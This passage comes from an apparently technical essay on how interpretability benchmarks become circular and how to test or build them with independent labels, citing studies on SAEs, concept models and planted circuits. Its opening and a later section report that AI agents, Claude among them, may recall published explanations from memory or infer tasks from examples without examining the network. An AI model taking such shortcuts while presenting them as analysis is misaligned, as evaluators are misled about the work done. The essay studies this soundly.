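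The overlap was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, its descriptions mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers weren't perfect. However, one description from the simpler system used "name mover", a term the original researchers had coined for that component's role.

To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for this circuit with randomly shuffled ones. A system that relied only on memory would do equally well however much they shuffled. Both systems did much worse once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mix, so memory alone can't explain their scores. With less shuffling, performance hardly changed, either because the systems could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because they filled the gaps from memory. The test also can't rule out that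 the systems recalled the possible roles from memory and used the experimental results only to choose among them.

An agent's memory of a published explanation is most harmful when that explanation is wrong or incomplete. In one circuit, the original researchers described a component as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent could lose a point for reporting this result, even though recalling the published description would earn it. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a supplementary test that swaps components inside the network and doesn't use published explanations.

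## Checks that expose circularity in an existing benchmark

A reviewer who has found an overlap between a benchmark's labels and a method still has to find out whether the overlap affects the scores. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. Null controls and tests of the metric need no new labels, a label swap needs a second source of labels, and an audit needs people. Moving to another layer or network comes last because it can mean repeating all the other work.

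### Null controls

A null control runs the benchmark on something that contains nothing to discover, such as an untrained network or randomly chosen concepts. If the score stays high, it can't be evidence of discovery. The deletion tests at the penultimate layer would fail this control, because the importance methods that do best on them get perfect scores even for random directions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained network with three random versions:

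- one with random numbers in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- one that did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the network as it was before training

They also fed noise to the trained network, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. For every SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

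In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. A high average fuzzing score is therefore poor evidence that training produced the features.

Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and their results don't imply it. A random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "contract" always enters as the same vector, it can leave a recognisable trace in later layers, and an SAE can learn a feature for it that "the word contract" would describe correctly. Consistent with this, features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A wide range isn't enough to show quality, since features from the noise control also responded to a wide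 range of tokens.

So an untrained network still has some consistent patterns. It is a good control for claims about learned concepts, but a reviewer who wants to know what score to expect with no consistent pattern at all needs something closer to the noise control.

A March 2025 update to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) seems to point the other way, but the two studies are compatible because they mostly used different scores. The update compared SAEs from a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The SAEs from the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP, one of the two metrics that Chanin's audit later rejected. Several SAEBench metrics need the network to represent something specific, such as a person's profession, which an untrained network probably does badly. *SAEBench* also warns that most of its metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same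 model. TPP, for example, measures changes in classifier accuracy, which starts much lower on an untrained network.

### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds. They tested three baselines, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

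- a frozen decoder, with directions fixed at random values
- a frozen encoder, with random weights that largely determine which inputs activate each feature
- a soft-frozen decoder, with directions that can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points

In their main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretation and fully trained SAEs score 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests edits to single attributes. They conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

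Only the soft-frozen baseline does this well throughout, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, so training can move it a long way towards a useful direction. The fully frozen versions did worse on most scores. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 and the frozen encoder scored 0.63. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

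Sparse probing looks weakest in this comparison. At one sparsity level, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. This is consistent with Chanin's finding that probing tracks SAE quality better than TPP or SCR, because a score can rise with quality even from a high baseline. Readers need that baseline to interpret the score.

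### Setting a pass mark

A real network's score might exceed a single random network's score by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The researcher runs the same method on many randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. If none of 19 does, the real score is the highest of 20, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. With only five random networks, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

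The randomisation also has to preserve any property that could produce a high score by itself. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, in which the concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values between locations destroys this smoothness, so every concept in the study easily scored higher than its shuffled version. The stricter control uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, each with its own SAE. A score passes if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from these control networks.

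Passing a null control doesn't rule out circularity. In the six-animal example, an untrained network would probably have no unit that fires on exactly the four images CLIP labels as pets. Method A's score would therefore fall on that network, and the benchmark would pass the control. But on the trained network, Method A and the labels would still agree about the bear.

### When random concepts score higher

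Faithfulness scores measure how closely an explanation reproduces a network's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested such scores on three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation uses the final layer's own weights as its concept directions and importances. The second uses the same directions with random importances, and the third uses random directions and random importances.

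They compared their own score, SURF, with two others on a ResNet-50 classifier. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues rebuilds activations with a small trained network. The score from a method called ICE also rebuilds the activations, but without training anything extra. SURF multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds the results to get the class score. The first three rows give the share of images for which the explanation leads to the same class as the network. The last row gives SURF's error in the class probabilities, from 0 (best) to 1.

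| Score | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| completeness, same class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE, same class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, same class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Completeness ranks random concepts far above the network's own weights, probably because its extra network has about a million trained parameters, enough to recover the class from meaningless directions. Training the extra network with a different objective removed this reversal, but completeness was then about 6% in all three settings, which is no better as a ranking. ICE detects random concepts but not random importances, because its formula doesn't include importances.

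SURF orders the three explanations correctly, but its perfect score in the first column is guaranteed because the formula performs the same calculation as the final layer. Only the random settings provide evidence for SURF. A method that returned the final layer's weights would also get a perfect SURF score, even if no one could recognise any of its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting interpretability alongside SURF.

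### Damaging the labels to test the metric

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests of Oikarinen and colleagues check whether a metric detects when a description is too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels test removes about half of a concept's positive labels at random, and the extra-labels test doubles their number by adding false ones. Both changes should lower the score.

Suppose a unit fires on exactly 10 of 100,000 inputs, and these are the only inputs with the concept.

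| Labels | Positive labels | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half missing | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| doubled | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

Recall fails to detect the extra labels, and precision fails to detect the missing ones. Accuracy barely changes in either case, because almost all inputs are correct negatives whatever happens to the ten positives. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures are due to rare concepts. On concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test.

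They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. For each metric, they calculated the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90% in every version of the tests. The table gives some results for real units.

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Passes |
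|---|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

Only the five metrics marked "yes" passed, out of 18. Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog". These categories better match real descriptions, which are too broad in systematic ways.

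These tests can't show that the source of the labels is biased. Oikarinen and colleagues ran them only with labels they treated as correct, and they describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a reviewer applies the tests to the CLIP labels in the six-animal example, which wrongly count the bear as a pet. Method A's unit matches these labels perfectly, so its IoU is 1. Removing two of the four positive labels lowers it to 0.5, and adding two false ones lowers it to 0.67. IoU therefore passes both tests even though the bear's label is wrong.

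### Swapping the labels

In a label-swap test, a reviewer scores the same methods on the same inputs with labels from a different source. Suppose method A and a suspect label rule are each wrong on 20% of items, including 15% where both are wrong. Method B is wrong on 10%, independently of the rule. A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.74 by the agreement formula. The reviewer then obtains new labels that are wrong on 5% of items, independently of everything else.

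| | Suspect rule | New labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A minus B | +0.16 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

A's lead of 0.16 becomes a deficit of 0.09. This change of 0.25 is called the interaction because it measures how much the gap between the methods depends on the labels. It is more informative than the fall in A's score, since noisier labels would lower every method's score.

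Noise alone can produce a small interaction. If the rule's errors were independent of both methods, A would score 0.68 and B 0.74, so the gap would change from −0.06 to −0.09. That accounts for 0.03 of the 0.25 interaction. The other 0.22 comes from the errors that A shares with the rule beyond the 4% expected by chance, which count twice (2 × 0.11). Independent noise can't reverse a ranking, except through luck in a small sample. If A's and B's errors are unrelated, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,000 items, so luck isn't a plausible explanation.

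With yes-or-no labels, the interaction depends only on the items where the two label sources disagree, 23% of the total. A matches the suspect rule's label on 78% of these items and B on 24%.

The swap still can't show which source is wrong. Suppose the suspect rule were correct. A would then be wrong on 10% of items, B on 26%, and the new labels on 23%. B and the new labels would both be wrong on 17.5% of items, so the new labels would favour B, and the scores would be exactly the same. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests in the United States, describes the same problem. When a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect one, either could be wrong, and statistics can't settle which.

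Evidence from outside the scores can show whether a benchmark is circular. Tracing where the new labels came from may show that they share nothing with B. People can also judge the items on which the label sources disagree. In the original example, these are 23% of all items, and people would find the suspect rule wrong on 19 of every 23 of them.

A swap is harder to interpret when the two sources use different scales. Replacing CLIP similarity with mpnet similarity changed the order of MILAN(b) and Network Dissection on output neurons, but it also made every method's score much lower. Subtracting one gap from the other would mean little in this case, so comparing rankings is safer.

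### Keeping the images fixed

Switching to another labelled dataset to swap the labels also changes the images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by explaining one scene classifier using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with ADE20k than with Pascal. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* gives the number as 69. Only 7 of those 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons with several meanings explain little of the disagreement.

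Concept activation vectors changed just as much. For 32 concepts, the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, even though they detected their concepts well in their own datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the photographs are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

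If a ranking reversed between these datasets, the labels might therefore not be the cause. The reviewer should first change only the labels, then change the images in a separate test. When a benchmark uses the concept vectors as reference directions, a method could also lose points simply because it learned from different photographs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images similar to those the network learned from, and their supplement describes a way to measure that similarity. They retrained the classifier's final layer on each dataset to copy the original classifier's predictions. The retrained version matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k suits this classifier better, though neither is a very good match.

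### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

In a human audit, people judge a sample of items without seeing the rule's label or the method's answer. It is natural to spend their time on disagreements, where somebody must be wrong. But shared errors only occur among agreements. This is how 1,000 items divide up in the running example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| method and rule both right | 750 | 720 |
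| method and rule both wrong | 150 | 20 |
| only the method wrong | 50 | 80 |
| only the rule wrong | 50 | 180 |
| total agreements | 900 | 740 |

Of A's 900 agreements, 150 are shared errors, so a random sample of 300 agreements should contain about 50, and usually between 37 and 63. A sample of the same size from B's agreements should contain about 8. If A's errors were independent of the rule's, A's sample should contain about 18. Shared errors occur only among agreements, so an audit of any size would find none among A's disagreements.

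Correcting the labels only where a method disagrees with them makes the scores more misleading. A would get credit for the 50 items on which it was right and the rule was wrong, so its score would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although its true accuracy is 0.80. B's score would rise to 0.92. A would still rank first, and the ranking would now appear to be backed by human judgement.

Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against it. In the FDA's example, a new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on seven of those 211. Rechecking the nine disagreements and correcting the comparison test's results raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right for only 96.4% of the patients. Even a coin flip in place of the recheck would tend to raise the agreement, because the correction can turn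 disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically don't recommend the practice. The FDA says an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the agreements, as well as the disagreements, against a proper reference standard.

An audit of both groups is enough to estimate a method's true accuracy. Suppose the reviewer samples 300 of A's agreements and 100 of its disagreements. If people find that 50 of the agreements are wrong and that A is right on 50 of the disagreements, the estimate is

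true accuracy = 0.90 × (250/300) + 0.10 × (50/100) = 0.80

The weights 0.90 and 0.10 are the shares of agreements and disagreements in the whole benchmark. Without them, the estimate would depend on how many items of each kind the reviewer chose to sample.

The auditors will make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5% of items at random, they will report about 60 shared errors for A instead of 50, and about 22 for B instead of 8. Auditor errors matter most when shared errors are rare. Collecting several ratings per item helps. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a statistical way to combine ratings that needs about a fifth as many for the same accuracy. More ratings don't help if the auditors, the rule and the method all lack the same information, as with dental lesions that don't show on an X-ray.

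For rare concepts, a random sample of agreements consists almost entirely of items that lack the concept. Suppose the rule and the method agree on 9,800 images, and both label the concept as present in only 100 of them. A random sample of 300 would include about three of those 100. The reviewer can instead check all 100 positive agreements and a random 200 of the negative ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. The same paper on crowd-sourced evaluation chooses which inputs to show raters by importance sampling, a more refined version of this idea. This reduced the cost of evaluating neuron explanations about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling.

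Some of the 50 shared errors may come from images that are hard in general. Comparing with B helps to check this, because B would then also repeat many of the rule's errors. The reviewer can then look for something the shared errors have in common, such as albatrosses photographed in front of forests.

### Trying another layer or another network

If a label rule and a method read the same layer, the reviewer can switch the rule to a different layer or network and keep the images, concepts and method the same. If the method's lead then shrinks much more than the other methods' scores do, the shared layer probably contributed to that lead. As with any label swap, people still have to check which labels are better.

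Running a whole benchmark at another layer can expose scores that hold only at one layer, such as the perfect deletion scores of gradient times input at the penultimate layer. The reviewer can't use SURF for this comparison, because its formula applies only to the final linear layer. Another layer would need a different score, and any change in the ranking could then come from the score or from the layer.

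A metric can also fail at another layer for reasons unrelated to circularity. One SAEBench metric measures feature absorption, where, for example, a feature for "starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short" because the feature for "short" already includes that information. An earlier version of the metric deleted features and measured the effect on the model's answer. This doesn't work in later layers, where the model has already copied the first letter to the position from which it will answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare SAE features with the direction of a linear classifier, which is possible at every layer. This method relies more heavily on the linear representation hypothesis, because it treats the classifier's direction as the true one.

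The size of the network can matter as much as the layer. Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random networks much better in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest. Earlier research on single-layer models also found a clear difference. A reviewer who ran the null control only on a small network could have concluded that the score was sound.

Changing the network under study does not remove an overlap between the model that labels the benchmark and the method being tested. If CLIP labels the images and a method also uses CLIP to name units, both will make the same mistakes about albatrosses whether the network is a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. A ranking that stays the same across ten networks is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the network, but it may still depend on CLIP.

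## Building a benchmark with independent labels

Checks on a finished benchmark can reveal a shared source of errors, but fixing it may mean relabelling everything. Someone building a new benchmark can avoid much of that work. The first step is deciding what the labels should describe.

### What a label can be true of

The label "striped" can mean that the input photograph shows stripes, that the network's activations carry information about stripes, or that stripes change what the network predicts. A correct label for the photograph doesn't prove that the network represents stripes or that they affect its prediction.

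*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests CBMs on drawings of fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, that differ in their body parts. A program draws every robot, so the labels are always right. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, and the CBM's concept detectors recognise knees no better than chance. "Has knees" is a correct label for many of these images, but nothing suggests that the network represents knees.

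One network represents foot shape but barely uses it. The robots have ten foot shapes, five pointy and five flat, and the training images include only six of them. Skirzyński and colleagues examined a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. They trained a simple classifier on the CEM's vectors for robots with the four new foot shapes, and it could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the six familiar shapes was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The CEM makes little use of the information about new shapes because its vectors encode it in a form that a model trained on familiar shapes can't reliably decode.

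A benchmark that treats image labels as a list of concepts the network must have learned penalizes a method for correctly finding no unit for a labelled concept, such as knees. To make claims about representation, the builder also needs evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. Claims about causes require an experiment that changes the concept or the unit and measures the effect on the output.

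The available sources of labels differ in what they can establish:

| Source | What the labels describe | Main cost | Methods it may favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | inputs | one judgement per input and concept | methods trained on similar annotations |
| a known rule | inputs and their classes | writing the generator | models with the same form as the rule |
| paired models | relative importance for the output | training at least two networks | methods that receive examples from the same dataset |
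| planted mechanisms | steps inside a small network | training a network for each task | methods that look for sparse circuits |
| interventions | effects on the output | running the network many times | methods that search with the same intervention |

### Data generated from a known rule

The robot generator can produce 7,680 different robots and decides each one's type with a logistic rule. It first computes a score:

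score = 6(closed mouth) + 6(round body) + 6(round head) + 6(antennae) + 6(triangular ears) + 8(pointy feet) − 3(knees) − 2(elbows) − 16.5

Each bracket is 1 if the robot has that part and 0 otherwise. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees, but none of the other parts, has a score of 6 + 6 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5 and an 89% probability of being a Glorp. If it also had elbows, the score would be −1.5 and the probability about 0.2%.

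Once the generator exists, producing labels takes almost no work, and the builder can change one property of the data at a time. The labelling doesn't use a model, so the labels can't contain a model's errors.

However, the rule describes the data, not a network trained on them. Someone who knew every body part could predict a robot's type with 99% accuracy, but an ordinary neural network reached only 88%, so it hadn't learned the whole rule. A benchmark that used the formula's weights as the "true" importance of each concept to the network would be wrong about knees, which are part of the rule but which a network may be unable to detect.

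The form of the rule can also favour some models. A standard CBM predicts the class by weighting each concept, which suits a rule that adds up weighted body parts. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a benchmark with a different rule, in which a Sudoku board is valid only if every row, column and block is valid. The CBMs received these 27 conditions as their concepts. When models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest, the standard CBM classified about 80% of the boards and an ordinary network less than 3%.

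Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the CBM does well because it can learn the conditions separately from the rule that combines them. This is an advantage for tasks with that structure, such as checking whether a form is complete, but it depends on someone knowing the right concepts. The result doesn't show that CBMs are better in general, and Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are for diagnosing models rather than ranking them. Testing several rules, including some that don't match any of the models, would make a ranking more credible.

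### Two models trained on the same images

A builder can also use training to control what a network relies on. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) made 100,000 images by pasting one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bamboo forest. Every combination is equally common. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The dog should then matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and a good explanation method should find this difference.

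Yang and Kim checked that the training had worked by removing parts of the images. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

These results establish what each network depends on without using any of the methods under test. Yang and Kim call the benchmark BAM. One of its scores, the model contrast score, is the importance a method gives the object in the object network minus the importance it gives the object in the scene network. A method that gave everything zero importance would score zero.

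They also trained ten scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in one to ten of the scene classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten classes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The benchmark can therefore test against several degrees of importance.

TCAV, which uses concept activation vectors to measure how a concept affects a class, had the highest contrast score, just ahead of a heatmap method called GradCAM. But TCAV learned its dog direction from 100 BAM images with a dog and 100 scenes without one. These images specified the concept and included examples pasted in the same way, two advantages the heatmap methods didn't have. Yang and Kim didn't measure how much this helped. One way to measure it would be to learn the direction from ordinary photographs of dogs instead.

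Yeh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which networks relied on either an object or a caption printed on the image. Fifty people had to say which one each network used. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance, but with TCAV scores almost everyone did. Someone had already chosen "object" and "caption" as the concepts for TCAV to score, so the scores could show directly which one a network used, whereas a discovery method would have to find the concepts first.

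BAM's labels are only relative, and they can only be used to detect methods that give too much importance to something unimportant. They don't show whether the object network recognises a dog by its fur, its ears or its outline, so they can't be used to check a discovery method that gives any of these answers.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

To get labels for a network's internal steps, a builder can train the network to carry out steps chosen in advance. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, did this for 86 small transformers, the type of network used for language models. For most of them, the procedure was:

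1. Take a short program, for example one that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x", and compile it into a transformer whose steps are all known. Networks compiled this way look unnatural, with most weights equal to zero.
2. Assign each step to a component of a new, more ordinary network.
3. Run both networks on one input, but replace the result of one step with its value from another input. Train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
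4. Make similar replacements in components that have no assigned step, and train the network so that these don't change the output.

Without the last step, components outside the planted circuit also affected the output, so the circuit wasn't a complete account of the network. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card.

Because the circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could score discovery methods by comparing the connections each method found with the planted ones. ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on the network, did better than two methods that rely on gradients. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every replacement worked perfectly. The small gradients may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have in an ordinary network. A third gradient-based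 method, which averages gradients over several points, did about as well as ACDC, so any disadvantage can't apply equally to all of them.

The labels also depend on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

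A planted sparse circuit suits methods that look for sparse circuits, just as the artificial activations in SynthSAEBench suit methods that look for directions. It can't be used to test how well a method handles computations spread thinly over a whole network. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because each network performs only one task and has too few features for a meaningful test.

Even with a planted circuit, a poor choice of score can spoil the benchmark. A common score, faithfulness, measures how closely a circuit reproduces the network's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made variants of known circuits, all of the same size, and compared their faithfulness with how often they gave the same answers as the full network on new prompts. In one InterpBench task, with zeros as replacements, the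 circuit with higher faithfulness matched fewer of the network's answers in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and a variant. In those cases, it matched 61 percentage points fewer on average.

That is an extreme case. When the replacements came from other prompts, the worse of two variants scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons, depending on the InterpBench task. Geng and colleagues also used replacements from other prompts to measure agreement with the full network, so their standard fits this version of faithfulness better than the version with zeros. A builder who has planted a circuit is safest scoring methods against the circuit itself, as Gupta and colleagues did.

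### Describing the planted steps

InterpBench labels which components belong to a circuit, but a concept benchmark may also need labels for what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added such labels for 84 of the circuits in a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. Annotators traced each of 163 components back to a variable in the original program, wrote a short description and chose one of five role tags. In the network that computes fractions of "x", for example, one component detects "x" and is tagged "indicator", and another combines information across positions and is tagged "aggregator".

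The best agent chose the right tag for 79% of the components. For comparison, always answering "mapper" would be right for 44%, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag.

Khan and colleagues excluded the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John because agents might have memorised it. GPT-4 wrote at least some of the programs, so an agent based on a language model might still guess from a few inputs and outputs what program another language model would have written. Nobody has measured this, but one result shows that guessing can work. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. In four of them it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, and in 12 more it never intervened on the network. Its descriptions of the overall tasks were still as accurate as those of the agent that Khan and colleagues had designed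 to test its own hypotheses.

The descriptions of whole tasks therefore label what a network does rather than how it does it. Scores for individual components are better evidence about mechanisms, and Claude Code did worse on those.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the written descriptions, and both also powered some of the agents. To keep either judge from favouring its own answers, Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two scores. They also compared the results with human ratings of 68 component descriptions and found substantial agreement. This is a reasonable way to handle an overlap that would be difficult to remove.

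### Human labels

People are the most obvious independent source of input labels. They don't share a model with the methods, but they can lack the same information. For example, a dentist and an AI system reading the same X-ray both lack information that the X-ray doesn't show. Human labels also tend to favour concepts with everyday names and methods that learned from similar human annotations.

The labelling work grows with every concept added, and existing datasets are often poor. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and examined the ten datasets they used most. All ten had some concept labels that were noisy, missing or subjective. The most popular was the bird dataset CUB, which 72 of the papers used.

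A builder choosing between people and a model as the source of labels should measure each one's error rate separately for each concept, because sources with the same average accuracy can differ in how useful they are. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model as sources of corrections for a CBM's concept predictions. Each answered about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the accuracy gain that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave 11%. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, but the language model's errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the gains swapped too.

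### Tests that intervene on the network

Interventions can sometimes replace written labels. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure for systems that group a circuit's attention heads by function. If two heads have the same function, swapping them should barely change the network's predictions.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it takes information from, and another that determines what information it passes on. Haklay and colleagues swap the first set between two heads and measure how much the predicted probabilities for the next word change. They do the same with the second set and use the average of the two changes as a distance between the heads.

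Each head in a grouping gets a score based on its average distance a to the other heads in its group and its average distance b to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the head scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer, on average, to another group than to its own.

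On five circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the groups in published research scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the circuits, groupings with higher scores also agreed better with the published ones. On the fifth, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

Haklay and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It tests only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could swap the descriptions of two groups without lowering its score. Two heads can also look interchangeable because the network compensates for changes to either of them. A method that formed its groups by exchanging heads would have the same kind of built-in advantage that gradient times input has in deletion tests.

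Other interventions leave similar gaps. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) points out that replacing a component's activation can change the output through a parallel path that the network doesn't normally use. Steering a model with an SAE feature can show that the feature affects the output, but not that it is one of the network's basic units. If deleting a unit has no effect, the network may still represent the concept in many other places.

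### Separating discovery, tuning and scoring

An independent source of labels is easy to compromise later, so methods should discover concepts on one set of inputs, developers should tune them on another, and the benchmark should score them on a third. Geng and colleagues, for example, gave the discovery methods their own prompts, computed faithfulness on 100 others, and used 100 more for the final comparison.

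Splitting the data leaves less for discovery, a drawback that *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) discusses. However, the scoring set can be fairly small. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends holding out only about 15% of the data to check automatic descriptions of concepts.

A scoring set also becomes less reliable with reuse. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that once researchers have used held-out data, any further hypothesis they test on that data depends on the earlier results. If a developer sees a benchmark score, adjusts the method and tries again, the scoring set has become tuning data. A builder who plans several rounds of scoring can prepare a fresh set for each.

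Using separate inputs doesn't prevent circularity when the labels and the method are based on the same measurements. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) shows this for studies that estimate a hidden property of each cell from the activity of its genes, then test which genes vary with that property. Researchers can fit the model for this estimate on half of the cells, but applying it to the other half requires the same gene activity they are testing, so the results are still biased.

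The models used to build the benchmark should therefore also be separate from the models inside the methods it tests. The builder should list every model that labels inputs, generates images, writes candidate words or judges answers, along with the models they derive from. The builder should then compare this list with the models inside each method. To find unlisted overlaps, the builder can try to predict the labels from each component of the methods. Hagmann and Riezler use simple, transparent models this way to find inputs that determine the target exactly. Even without an overlap, CLIP's scores should predict labels for "striped" fairly well, because both depend on stripes, but they shouldn't reproduce every label.

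A word list can leave out a concept the task needs even when every label is right. In the robot data, the rule depends only on whether feet are pointy or flat. With that concept on its list, a CBM was 92% accurate after Skirzyński and colleagues corrected all its concept predictions. They also tried a list that annotators might have made from the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes shown there. Accuracy after the same corrections was 86%. The CBM was right on 77% of the robots with the other four foot shapes, which were not on the list. If the benchmark's own labels had used the same six shapes, the missing concept would have gone unnoticed.

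It is safer to take the scoring concepts from a source not used in discovery, and to give all methods the same candidate words, including plausible wrong answers such as "animal" for "dog". The builder should also fix the words, the metric and the treatment of ties before seeing any results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits, went further by finalising its analysis plan and two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, before the main experiment began.

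### When some overlap is acceptable

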